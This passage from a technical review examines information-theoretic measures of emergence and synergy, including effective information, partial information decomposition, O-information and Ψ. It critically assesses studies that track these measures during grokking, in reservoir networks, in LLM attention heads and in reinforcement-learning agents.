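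Truong concludes that effective information rises, not just that it doesn't fall, because there was some noise to remove. That doesn't follow, since removing noise can add an equal amount of overlap. Suppose states 1 and 2 each lead to 1 or 2 at random, and states 3 and 4 each lead to 3 or 4 at random. Output entropy is 2 bits and noise is 1 bit, so effective information is 1 bit. Now suppose the noise is removed so that states 1 and 2 both lead to 1, and states 3 and 4 both lead to 3. Output entropy also falls to 1 bit, so effective information is still 1 bit, even though the example meets the assumption.

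The other premises also have gaps. Truong defines the critical threshold as the budget at which the number of feasible mechanisms grows fastest, which doesn't guarantee that only one is feasible below it. Truong first conjectures that the non-degeneracy assumption holds for neural networks, then states it as fact in the conclusion. It is also unclear what the causal noise would be in the networks studied. Truong trained them on the full training set at every step, so there was no random choice of batches, and a frozen checkpoint of such a network computes a fixed function both before and after grokking.

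#### The experiments

Truong trained small transformers on modular addition in 111 runs, using seven primes between 23 and 97. The runs logged accuracy, the size of the weights and the size of the gradients. None of the four main results is a measurement of effective information:

- In the main set of 90 runs, 89 grokked, with an average final accuracy of 97.45% and a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Truong takes this as confirmation that all the networks converge to the same representation.
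- In 92% of runs, the size of the weights peaked before grokking, with a median lead of 1,050 steps.
- After rescaling, the accuracy curves fitted a standard S-shaped function well (R² = 0.93 per run).
- At a fixed share of the table, larger primes led to shorter delays.

The first result is weaker than it looks. A run counted as grokked only if its test accuracy passed 95%, and accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the narrow spread is partly a result of how runs were selected. Two networks with the same accuracy can also compute their answers differently.

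The early peak in the weights could be a useful warning sign because it doesn't depend on the test score. But it could also be explained more simply by the removal of the memorized solution, which Nanda and colleagues observed. In that case, we would expect the weights to shrink before or during the jump whether or not effective information changed.

Truong's original formula predicted that the delay would grow with the square of the prime. The fourth result contradicted this, and Truong then revised the formula to fit. The account of the failed runs is also inconsistent. It attributes four failures to the strongest weight penalty, but only three runs used that penalty, and elsewhere it reports that one of those three failed.

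Truong also predicts that language models trained with a stronger weight penalty will develop representations with more causal power. Because this prediction is about effective information itself, testing it would require an estimate of effective information from a network's activations, which the grokking runs did not include.

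## Synergy and Rosas's causal emergence

Hoel's causal emergence compares two descriptions of the same system. Another family of measures compares a whole system with its parts, using *synergy*, the information that several parts carry jointly and that no part carries alone. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Neither letter reveals the message on its own, but together they reveal all of it. If both letters contained the same unencrypted message, the information would be *redundant*, because either letter would be enough.

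### Splitting the information from two sources

Mutual information can't separate these cases by itself. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, therefore introduced *partial information decomposition*. It splits the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, give about a target Y into four parts. Redundant information (R) is available from either source, unique information (U₁ or U₂) from one source but not the other, and synergistic information (S) only from both together. The parts have to add up to the ordinary mutual informations:

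- I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁
- I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂
- I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

These are three equations with four unknowns, but in extreme cases they have only one solution if no part can be negative. Suppose X₁, X₂ and Y are all copies of one fair coin flip, so that all three mutual informations are 1 bit. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives U₂ + S = 0, so both are zero. The second equation then gives R = 1 bit, which means all the information is redundant.

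Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coins and Y is their XOR, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Knowing either coin alone leaves Y at even odds, so R, U₁ and U₂ are all zero. Knowing both coins determines Y, so all the information they give about Y is synergy, and S is 1 bit.

Addition modulo 97 works like XOR with 97 values, so all 6.6 bits that the two inputs give about the correct answer are synergy. This is true whether a network uses a lookup table or the Fourier circuit, so researchers would have to apply the measure to the network's internal parts to distinguish the two, as with effective information.

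Most cases are less clear-cut than XOR or a copied bit. If Y is the AND of two coins, so that it is 1 only when both are 1, each coin gives 0.311 bits about Y and the two together give 0.811. The equations then give S = R + 0.189, but R could be anything from 0 to 0.311. Fixing R requires an additional rule, called a *redundancy function*.

### Choosing a redundancy function

A common choice is the minimum-mutual-information rule, which defines redundancy as R = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}. For the AND gate, it gives 0.311 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy.

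Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, apply a different rule to the same gate. Their rule defines synergy as the most one can disclose about Y without disclosing anything about either coin alone. Here the best option is to disclose whether the coins match. If they differ, Y must be 0, and if they match, Y is 0 or 1 with equal chance. This disclosure lowers the average uncertainty about Y from 0.811 bits to 0.5, so the synergy is 0.311 bits, compared with 0.5 bits under the earlier rule.

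The minimum rule gives the largest redundancy R that the equations allow, and therefore the largest synergy S, because S increases with R. This matters for the language model studies that Riedl and Rosas review, which use this rule.

The minimum rule also gives a strange result when the target lists the results of two independent coin flips. Each coin provides one of the target's two bits, so we would expect 1 bit of unique information from each. The rule instead gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Williams and Beer's function, which takes the minimum separately for each outcome of the target and then averages, has the same problem. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that their function doesn't fully capture redundancy.

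An obvious repair is to require the *identity property*: when the target is a copy of the sources, their redundancy equals the mutual information between them. But *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that, with three or more sources, no redundancy function can satisfy both this property and Williams and Beer's axioms while keeping all the parts non-negative.

Three bits are enough to show the conflict. Let two be independent fair coin flips and the third their XOR, and let the target consist of all three. Each bit gives 1 bit of information about the target. Any two of them are independent, so by the identity property no two share any information. If no part is negative, the total must be at least 3 bits. But the target contains only 2 bits of information, because the third bit follows from the other two.

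Other desirable properties also conflict. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove that a decomposition can't keep all three of these properties of mutual information: no amount of information is negative, information about a compound target adds up piece by piece, and relabelling the variables' values changes nothing. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) reports a similar conflict between non-negative parts and a chain rule for sources. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches, with no consensus on which is best.

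No function can therefore have every desired property, so anyone who measures synergy has to choose which property to give up. The choice may not matter much in practice, since Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) write in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* that different functions tend to give qualitatively similar results.

### O-information

One way to avoid the choice is to measure only the difference between redundancy and synergy. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, proposed the *O-information*, Ω, for this purpose. It needs no target and works for any number of variables. It is the difference between two quantities:

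- Total correlation is the sum of the variables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy.
- Dual total correlation is the joint entropy minus the uncertainty that remains about each variable once all the others are known.

Two fair coins and their XOR each have an entropy of 1 bit, and their joint entropy is 2 bits. Total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Any two of the variables determine the third, so dual total correlation is 2 − 0 = 2 bits, and Ω = 1 − 2 = −1 bit. Three copies of one coin have a joint entropy of 1 bit, so Ω = (3 − 1) − (1 − 0) = +1 bit. Ω is negative when synergy dominates and positive when redundancy dominates.

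With two sources and a target, Ω equals R − S. Every redundancy function gives the same difference, because changing R changes S by the same amount.

| Two sources and a target | R (bits) | U₁ and U₂ (bits) | S (bits) | Ω (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND, minimum rule | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Target lists two separate coins, minimum rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

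Because O-information measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, a lot of structure can go undetected. Suppose each of three parts holds two bits, one from an XOR triple and one from a copied triple. The system has both synergy and redundancy, but Ω is −1 + 1 = 0, the same as for three unrelated coins. If Ω falls during training, synergy may have grown or redundancy may have shrunk. The sum of the two correlations, called S-information, helps distinguish these cases. It is 6 bits for the combined system and 0 for the unrelated coins.

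O-information has one advantage over effective information. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) notes that invertible transformations of individual variables leave it unchanged, so rescaling a neuron's activation has no effect. O-information still depends on which variables the analyst counts as the parts.

### Emergence as prediction that no part provides

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) uses synergy to define emergence by applying the decomposition to a system that changes over time. The sources are the parts' present states, and the target lies in the future. A macro variable V, computed from the parts, is *causally emergent* if it predicts something about the system's future that no part predicts alone. A stricter version requires that no group of up to k parts predicts it either. "Causal" here usually means only predictive. *Greater than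 the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) explains that the results can support claims about interventions if the probabilities come from interventions and some further conditions hold.

Their simplest example is a system whose only regularity is that its parity tends to persist. For three switches, each on or off, the parity is whether the number of "on" switches is even or odd. Every second, the switches move to a random arrangement, which has the same parity as before with probability 0.9. Knowing the state of one or two switches doesn't help predict any switch's next state or the next parity. But knowing the present parity gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the next parity, where 0.469 is the entropy of a 90:10 choice.

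Rosas and colleagues offer three ways to test for emergence:

- *Emergence capacity* is the synergy that the parts' present states have about the whole next state. Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has some emergent macro variable if and only if this is above zero, so nobody has to propose a candidate.
- The *unique-information criterion* tests a particular V. It requires V to have information about the next state that no part has alone.
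- The *practical score* is Ψ(V) = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(part now; V next), where the sum runs over all parts.

The first two need a redundancy function and take a great deal of computation for large systems. Ψ needs only ordinary mutual information between pairs of variables. For the switches, with V as the parity, Ψ is 0.531 − 0 = 0.531 bits.

However, this system shows no emergence in Hoel's original sense. The exact state of the switches also gives 0.531 bits about the next state, so moving to parity adds no effective information. In the 2025 version, moving to parity raises the score from 0.18 to 0.53 because the divisor falls from 3 bits to 1.

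Rosas and colleagues also object to setting a system to each of its states with equal probability, because that counts transitions the system may never make. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a survey, points out that their approach doesn't require researchers to find a coarse-graining first.

#### Which future the macro variable predicts

*Integrated information decomposition*, or ΦID, splits the target as well as the sources. For two parts, each of the four kinds of information in the present can reappear as any of the four kinds in the future, which gives 16 terms. Rosas and colleagues use these terms to divide emergence capacity in two. In *causal decoupling*, synergy in the present predicts a collective property in the future, as with the switches' parity. In *downward causation*, it predicts the future of individual parts.

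In one example of downward causation, the parity determines the next position of the first switch, while the other switches flip at random. Ψ is zero because the random flips make the next parity unpredictable. A second score, Δ, detects this case. It is the information V provides about a part's future, minus the sum of what the present parts provide separately, for whichever part makes this difference largest. Here, Δ is 1 bit. A third score, Γ, is the most information that V provides about the future of any one part. If Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, the system shows causal decoupling.

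#### What a positive Ψ guarantees

A positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence as Rosas and colleagues define it, under any redundancy function that meets their conditions. They measured Ψ in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. Some patterns of cells hold together and move across the grid like particles. In simulated collisions, the types of particle present had a Ψ of 0.58.

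But the definition also covers systems that few people would call emergent, such as two coins lying untouched on a table. Each coin's present state determines its future state, and the coins don't interact. Their parity also persists, and neither coin alone gives any information about it, so Ψ is 1 bit. Γ is zero, so the coins even count as causally decoupled.

A redundancy function with the identity property would give zero emergence capacity to independent parts that each stay constant. The conditions of Rosas and colleagues exclude such a function because they require synergy about the whole future to be at least as large as synergy about any summary of it, such as its parity. A positive Ψ therefore shows that a joint variable predicts something that no part predicts alone, but not that the parts interact. In a neural network, independent activations that each stay constant could also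 give a positive Ψ.

#### Why a negative Ψ settles nothing

Ψ > 0 isn't necessary for causal emergence, because the sum in Ψ's formula counts shared information once for every part that has it. Suppose each of three parts holds two bits. The parity of the first bits stays constant but can't be predicted from any single part, and the second bits are all copies of one bit that never changes. If V consists of the parity and the copied bit, it provides 2 bits of information about its own future. Each part provides 1 bit about V's future, from the copied bit, so Ψ = 2 − 3 = −1 even though the system has 1 bit of synergy from the parity. With ten parts, Ψ would be 2 − 10 = −8.

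Sas and colleagues correct for this by adding back the shared information. In the simplest version, they add (n − 1) times the information that all n parts share about V's future. With this correction, the example's value is +1 bit whether there are three parts or ten.

They tested the correction on ten simulated birds, using the flock's centre of mass as V. When the birds did not avoid one another, they circled in a rigid formation, and the correction raised the average Ψ from −1.39 to 0.66. For schools of ten real fish, it raised the score from about 0 to 0.98.

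But the correction needs a redundancy function, so it loses Ψ's main advantage. Sas and colleagues used the minimum rule, which adds back as much as possible. A function that found a third less shared information would have left the rigid flock's score at about zero. The amount of correction also affects the ranking. A looser flock scored higher than the rigid one with the simplest correction, but the rigid flock scored highest with the full correction.

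### Should claims of emergence in AI require synergy?

Riedl and Rosas point out that AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for interactions between attention heads, for groups of agents that outperform a single agent, and for people who do better with an AI's help. Without a shared definition, nobody can compare or test these claims. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. They write that this criterion, unlike Wei and colleagues' account of emergent abilities, doesn't depend on how anyone scores performance.

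That is true only if the target isn't itself a score. Suppose a model answers with two digits and gets each one right half the time, independently of the other. The sources are whether each digit is right. If the target is an exact match, the case is an AND gate, with 0.5 bits of synergy under the minimum rule. If the target is the number of correct digits, the synergy is 1 bit. The outputs are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the scoring rule. Synergy can help identify scoring artifacts only if researchers choose a target that isn't a score, such as the network's later activations.

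Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine the parts, the target, the timescale or the redundancy function. They recommend stating each choice, trying at least one alternative, and checking the result with a second redundancy function from a different family.

The number of terms also grows so fast with the number of sources that a full decomposition is intractable for six or more. Researchers therefore often measure emergence capacity for every pair of parts and take the median. For the three switches, the median is zero because no pair predicts its own future, even though Ψ is 0.531 bits.

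One of their examples is an experiment by Riedl in which groups of ten language-model agents each proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden total. The agents learned only whether their group's sum was too high or too low. Both Ψ and the pairwise test were significantly above zero, but neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted which groups succeeded. Groups did better only when they had both, so even a genuine finding of synergy doesn't show that a system has become more capable.

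Riedl and Rosas answer four objections:

- Simpler measures such as mutual information might be enough. They reply that these mix up synergy and redundancy, and that the decomposition is useful for interpreting simpler tests even when nobody calculates it.
- O-information might work just as well. They accept it as a practical summary but say that precise claims still need the distinction between synergy and redundancy.
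- Other frameworks, such as hypergraphs and causal abstraction, already describe interactions among many parts. They answer that these don't identify what type of information an interaction carries about a target.
- Attention heads, groups of agents and human–AI teams might be too different to compare. They consider this an empirical question, which their predictions can help to settle. One of these is that grokking is a shift from redundancy to synergy.

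The first two replies defend the vocabulary better than they defend the measurement. If researchers use the decomposition only to interpret other tests, the criterion is less precise and harder to falsify than the proposal suggests. A more serious problem than any of the four objections is that two careful researchers using different redundancy functions can get different amounts of synergy from the same data.

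### How common synergy is, and how easily models miss it

A criterion based on synergy is useful only if unorganized systems don't routinely meet it. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) tested this by assigning random probabilities to all 2ⁿ patterns of n on/off variables and calculating the average O-information, which falls without limit as n grows. When all possible distributions are equally likely, their formula gives an average of about −1.6 bits for ten variables, which is more negative than XOR's O-information, and each further variable lowers the average by about 0.28 bits.

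The same happens with continuous variables with a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. For three variables, synergy dominates in about 63% of the space of possible correlations. For eight variables, it took more than 1,000 random draws to find one system in which redundancy dominated.

A negative O-information is therefore weak evidence of organization, because a large random system would probably have one too. Riedl and Rosas recommend comparing any result with random systems of the same size. *Statistical Dark Matter* doesn't establish that real systems are as synergistic as random ones. Evolution, for example, may favour redundancy because it protects against errors.

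The paper's other main finding is that common statistical models miss much of the synergy in data. Liardi and colleagues generated data with interactions among three or more variables and fitted models that allow only pairwise interactions. The models matched the original averages and covariances to within about 1%. But they had higher O-information and lower S-information than the original data, which together strongly suggest that they had lost synergy. The loss grew with the number of variables.

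Researchers who treat activations as Gaussian to simplify the calculation may underestimate synergy. Riedl and Rosas warn that with small samples, simple estimates of mutual information are too high and inflate synergy. If activations become less Gaussian as a network trains, the error from the Gaussian assumption could change too, and that alone could make measured synergy rise or fall.

*Statistical Dark Matter* proves that synergy can't dominate, meaning O-information can't be negative, in a chain where each variable depends only on the one before it. The layers of a simple feedforward network form such a chain if each layer counts as one variable. The result applies whatever the network learns, so a search for synergy has to use smaller parts, such as neurons or attention heads.

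## Synergy measured during training

Only a few researchers have measured synergy, or Rosas's causal emergence, throughout the training of a neural network. They have studied a small network that groks modular addition, a recurrent network that predicts time series, a language model, and agents that learn from rewards. The modular addition experiment comes closest to a test with a known answer, because Nanda and colleagues had already reverse-engineered a network that learned a similar task.

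### Modular addition

In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer of 250 neurons on addition modulo 97. They trained each network on 40% of the addition table and repeated every setting with five random seeds.

The study measured the hidden layer with O-information, which is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. It first grouped neurons with similar activations into 10 clusters, because 250 neurons have far too many subsets to check. It then computed the O-information of every subset of the clusters, taking the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy. The two values usually come from different subsets, so synergy and redundancy can rise at the same time.

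Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, turned out to matter a great deal. With a low weight decay of 0.1 (the paper also gives this value as 0.01), Clauw and colleagues describe five phases:

1. Feature learning: synergy is low and redundancy is high.
2. Emergence: synergy rises quickly while redundancy falls, the most synergistic subset grows, and the test loss peaks.
3. Divergence: synergy and redundancy both fall, and the subset shrinks.
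4. Delayed emergence: synergy and redundancy both rise quickly, and the subset grows again.
5. Decoupling: synergy falls, redundancy rises, and accuracy on unseen sums improves.

With a weight decay of 2.0, the networks generalized sooner and skipped the divergence and delayed-emergence phases. Synergy rose to a single, higher peak, and decoupling followed immediately. Networks with no weight decay but unusually large starting weights also skipped those phases, although their redundancy dropped well before synergy rose.

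This order of events is compatible with what Nanda and colleagues found. The rise in synergy could reflect the growth of a generalizing circuit, and the later fall could reflect the removal of the memorized solution. But Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer, and Clauw and colleagues did not look for a circuit in their networks, so nobody knows whether the two sequences match.

#### The early peak

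Clauw and colleagues suggest that a small synergy peak early in training predicts whether a network will grok. Networks with a weight decay of 0.1 or 2 had such a peak and grokked. Networks with a weight decay of 10 or 50 had less synergy and never grokked. The results were similar for the scale of the starting weights. Synergy peaked at a scale of 8, but when the scale was too low or too high, it dropped quickly and never recovered.

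Networks trained under these settings differ in much more than whether they grokked. A weight decay of 50 is 500 times as strong as one of 0.1, and a penalty that strong will change the activations regardless of what the network learns. A better comparison would use runs that have the same settings but different seeds, where only some generalize, as in the runs by Manir and Rupa. Clauw and colleagues report no statistical tests, and write that verifying the hypothesis will require such tests and a wider variety of models.

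#### The subnetwork test

Clauw and colleagues tested whether the synergistic neurons cause generalization by taking the most synergistic subset from the emergence phase, setting all other neurons to zero, and training the subset alone. They did the same with the leftover neurons. At a weight decay of 2.0, the synergistic subnetwork grokked in fewer epochs than the full network. With large starting weights, it took about as long as the full network.

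However, in the networks whose synergy rose straight to a peak, the leftover neurons did almost as well as the synergistic ones. Clauw and colleagues concede that the contrast is "not that large" and call for a better way to form the clusters. They still interpret the results as preliminary evidence that the synergistic subnetworks are causally related to generalization.

Training a group of neurons alone shows whether the group can learn addition, but it doesn't show whether the original network relied on that group. If 250 neurons are more than the task needs, many subsets could learn it. A more direct test would be to remove the group from a trained network without retraining, as Nanda and colleagues did with the circuit's frequencies.

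#### What the estimate can detect

To estimate entropies, Clauw and colleagues rescale each cluster's activations to follow a Gaussian distribution and then treat all the clusters as jointly Gaussian. The result depends only on the correlations between pairs of clusters, which are enough to detect some synergy. For example, if a neuron adds two independent inputs and noise, all with equal variance, the O-information of the neuron and its two inputs is −0.21 bits.

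But the method would miss the synergy in modular addition itself. Suppose three neurons hold a, b and a + b modulo 97. Any two of them are independent, so every correlation is zero and the Gaussian estimate of O-information is 0, while the true value is −6.6 bits. The peaks that Clauw and colleagues found are therefore peaks in synergy that shows up in pairwise correlations, and other synergy could have changed at other times.

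Grouping similar neurons into clusters hides the redundancy among them. Ten clusters have 968 subsets of three or more, and picking the most extreme of 968 noisy estimates exaggerates both synergy and redundancy. The growth of the synergistic subset also needs to be compared with random systems, where larger sets are also more synergistic. The published curves are normalized to run from 0 to 1, which hides how large the changes were and whether O-information ever changed sign.

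### A fixed reservoir with a trained bottleneck

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, tracked Ψ, the practical score for Rosas's causal emergence.

Rajpal and Goodman trained networks to predict the next step of a ten-dimensional signal. They generated each signal from a dynamical system with only three variables, such as the chaotic Lorenz system, by projecting it into ten dimensions with a random rotation and adding some noise. They used three systems for training and three others for testing.

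The signal drives a "reservoir" of 500 interconnected neurons whose weights never change. Training adjusts only a linear bottleneck layer, which compresses the 500 activations to a few numbers, and a linear readout, which turns those numbers into a prediction. Networks with a bottleneck could predict new rotations and new systems, while those without one learned the training data but failed on both.

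Rajpal and Goodman treated the 500 reservoir neurons as the parts. For the macro variable, they reduced the bottleneck's activity at each epoch to its three main directions of variation. Prediction error fell steadily over the 100 epochs of training, but Ψ fell to a minimum and then rose to its highest value. Ψ ended higher on harder tasks.

#### Macro and micro predictability

Rajpal and Goodman then separated Ψ into its two components. Macro predictability is the information the macro variable gives about its own future, and micro predictability is the sum of the information each neuron gives about that future. Considered separately, each component was higher when prediction error was lower. In a regression that included both, higher macro predictability still went with lower error, but higher micro predictability went with higher error.

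Among networks whose macro variables are equally predictable, those in which each neuron carries less information about the macro variable tend to predict better. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that good representations are both predictive and widely distributed, and that Ψ captures both qualities.

Ψ can rise without an increase in synergy if redundancy falls. With 500 neurons, Ψ subtracts the information they share up to 500 times. Suppose the macro variable gives 5 bits about its own future and each neuron gives 0.10 bits about that future. Ψ is then 5 − 50 = −45. If each neuron instead gives 0.08 bits and nothing else changes, Ψ rises to −35, and lower redundancy could account for the whole rise.

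Rajpal and Goodman acknowledge that Ψ can be negative in large systems but still use it to compare degrees of emergence. They divide each curve by its absolute value at the first epoch, so this example would appear as a rise from −1 to −0.78. They also use a Gaussian estimate, which detects only linear relationships.

#### What reorganizes if the reservoir is fixed?

The bottleneck doesn't feed back into the reservoir, so the 500 neurons behave the same way for a given signal at the first epoch and the last. Their emergence capacity, the synergy they carry about their joint future, therefore can't change. Only the macro variable changes, because Rajpal and Goodman redefine it at every epoch. Similarly, an observer of the counter on its ring of six squares could switch from the low/high grouping to odd/even and find a much better law, although the counter would move exactly as before.

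If the bottleneck counts as part of the network, training does change how the whole network makes its predictions, and finding a good coarse-graining is an achievement of learning. On this view, though, the macro variable that training finds was already available in the reservoir, so the curve reflects the search for that variable and is not evidence of new dynamics among the neurons.

Rajpal and Goodman link the turning point in Ψ to grokking, calling the fall a memorization phase and the rise a generalization phase. But they report no long delay like the one in grokking; the error simply falls. Every batch also contains new rotations and new starting points, so there is no fixed set of examples to memorize. The network could still specialize in the three training systems, but in the trained networks the error on new systems was typically about the same as on new rotations of the training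 systems.

In recordings from eight rats that learned a maze over eight sessions, Ψ again fell and then rose in both brain regions studied. It reached its minimum before the error in decoding the rats' movements did. Unlike the reservoir, the rats' neurons could change with learning. But the macro variable came from a new decoder for each session, and eight sessions give very few points for fitting a curve to each rat's data.

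### Attention heads in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured synergy between attention heads as language models responded to 60 short prompts, with tasks ranging from correcting grammar to writing stories. They treated each generated token as a time step, with 100 tokens per response, and described each head's state at each step by a single number, the length of its output vector.

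For each pair of attention heads, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used ΦID to calculate the synergy and redundancy that persist from one token to the next. They ranked the heads by average synergy and by average redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, the heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were the most redundant. The researchers call the middle layers a *synergistic core*, after a similar finding in the human brain. They found the same pattern in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where they compared experts (subnetworks that the model uses selectively) instead of heads.

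Applying the method to checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters, shows how the core develops. At the earliest checkpoints, the ranks showed no pattern across the layers. The peak in the middle layers then appeared gradually and stabilized. This is good evidence that the core comes from training and not from the transformer architecture alone.

However, we can't tell from ranks whether synergy increased. The average difference between the two ranks is zero in every network, trained or untrained, because both rankings assign the same set of numbers. If the synergy of every pair doubled, no rank would change. The checkpoints therefore show where the relatively synergistic heads are, but not how much synergy the model has. The change is also gradual, so there is no jump to explain. It would be useful to know whether the core appears before or after induction heads, whose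 formation is a known reorganization.

The analysis also reduces each head's output to one number, which discards its direction, and compares heads only in pairs, which misses synergy that requires three or more. The redundancy function is also in doubt. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give the formula of Williams and Beer, while Riedl and Rosas say the study used the minimum-mutual-information rule. Either function can give positive values for both redundancy and synergy when applied to two unrelated coins.

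#### Interfering with the core

The interventions are better evidence that the ranking identifies something important. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that switching off heads from most to least synergistic changed the models' predictions more than switching off heads at random. They also added noise to some of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter of the heads, much less when it was in random heads, and least when it was in the redundant heads.

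Because the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, these comparisons mix the effects of synergy and depth. Comparing heads within the same layer would separate the two. Depth isn't an obvious explanation, though, since Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies in which middle layers could be skipped or removed with little loss.

They also further trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, updating the synergistic half led to higher MATH accuracy than updating a random half (effect size about 1.4) or the redundant half (about 5.0). An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, so a modest gain can have a large effect size if the five runs in each group vary little.

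In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorization, which can happen anywhere in a network, while reinforcement learning encourages generalization. This is plausible, but the two procedures also used different training data.

### Agents that learn from rewards

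In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) studied agents in six simulated environments, from a pendulum-balancing task to Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They used two learning algorithms and two network architectures in each environment, with ten seeds per combination, for 240 runs in all. At 21 points in each run, they froze the agent and recorded the activations of 64 hidden units during ten test episodes.

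A full decomposition for 64 parts is impossible, so the units were divided into two groups and the activations in each group were averaged. ΦID was then used to calculate how much synergy the two averages carry about their own future. Averaging removes any synergy among units in the same group.

Pigozzi and Levin hypothesized that causal emergence in successful agents changes in the direction of higher reward. To test this, they summarized each trajectory of causal emergence by statistics such as its trend, spread and number of peaks. They found the combination of statistics that best predicted reward, then calculated how closely the overall change from start to finish pointed in that direction. A score of 1 means exactly the same direction, and −1 means the opposite.

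The scores were 0.99 for the pendulum, 1.00 for a lunar lander, 0.86, 0.35 and 0.49 for three walking robots, and −0.95 for Crafter. Pigozzi and Levin suggest that the agents in Crafter may spend more time on early exploration. Scores for individual steps, rather than the overall change, were close to zero in every environment.

A high score doesn't mean that causal emergence rose with the reward, because the statistics also describe the trajectory's spread and peaks. The result also isn't specific to causal emergence, since its scores were not significantly different from those of standard measures such as entropy and the size of the activations.

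In all six environments, causal emergence measured over the first 20% of each run predicted the final reward better than any single standard measure. When Pigozzi and Levin combined the five standard measures, the combination predicted better than causal emergence in four environments and worse in one. Adding causal emergence to the combination improved the predictions in three environments and did not worsen them in the others, so it seems to carry some information that the standard measures lack.

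However, the comparison omits an obvious competitor, the agent's reward during the first 20% of training, which probably predicts its final reward well. The 40 runs in each environment also mix different algorithms and architectures. If the predictor pools them, as it appears to, causal emergence could improve the prediction partly by indicating which algorithm trained the agent. Pigozzi and Levin write that their results can't establish whether causal emergence drives learning.

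### Is grokking a shift from redundancy to synergy?

Riedl and Rosas conjecture that redundancy dominates while a network memorizes, and that the balance shifts abruptly to synergy when the network generalizes. In their explanation, the cause is the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. If a single source gives information about the answer, small changes to individual weights reduce the error at once. If the information is synergistic, no source helps alone, and the gradients are close to zero. Training therefore produces redundant representations first, and synergistic ones appear only after it reaches a coordinated set of weights.

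In modular addition, the conjecture has to be about redundancy among hidden neurons, where Riedl and Rosas propose to measure it, because the inputs' information about the sum is all synergy even when a network memorizes. They would count the conjecture as confirmed if the O-information of the hidden representation changes from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy and a penalty on O-information delays the jump. A smooth drift of O-information with training accuracy would falsify it.

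Many possible outcomes meet neither condition, such as a change of sign well before the jump or a rise in synergy followed by a fall. Riedl and Rosas cite the experiment by Clauw and colleagues as partial support for the conjecture. Early on, redundancy fell and synergy rose, which fits the conjecture, but synergy then fell and redundancy rose as test accuracy improved.

The timing is also doubtful. If synergy tracks a circuit like the one Nanda and colleagues found, it should change well before the jump rather than during it.

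#### Evidence from related work

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from the test that Riedl and Rosas propose. Some earlier work supports the general direction. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite studies from 2017 and 2021 in which learned representations moved from redundancy to synergy during training, although neither study was about grokking.

Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues found the opposite in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025). They trained a tensor network, a type of model borrowed from quantum physics, to distinguish low-resolution pictures of dresses, sneakers and bags. The O-information of its three output scores jumped from negative to positive after eight or nine passes through the training data, at the point they identify as grokking. In a second model, which overfitted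 satellite images of farmland, O-information stayed negative.

| | Before generalization | During generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture of Riedl and Rosas | Redundancy dominates | Abrupt shift to synergy |
| Clauw and colleagues, low weight decay | Synergy rises, falls, and rises again together with redundancy | Synergy falls, redundancy rises |
| Clauw and colleagues, high weight decay | Synergy rises to a single peak | Synergy falls, redundancy rises |
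| Pomarico and colleagues, clothing pictures | Synergy dominates the outputs | Abrupt shift to redundancy |

The result from Pomarico and colleagues doesn't refute the conjecture, because they measured outputs instead of hidden neurons. Whether their model grokked is also questionable. Its training accuracy levelled off at about 70%, so it never fitted its training set, and it recognized fewer than 10% of the bags in the test set.

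Successful learning doesn't always produce redundant outputs, although redundancy has been interpreted as a signature of it. For example, suppose a perfect classifier for three equally common classes outputs 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Any two outputs determine the third, and the O-information is −0.42 bits, so synergy dominates.

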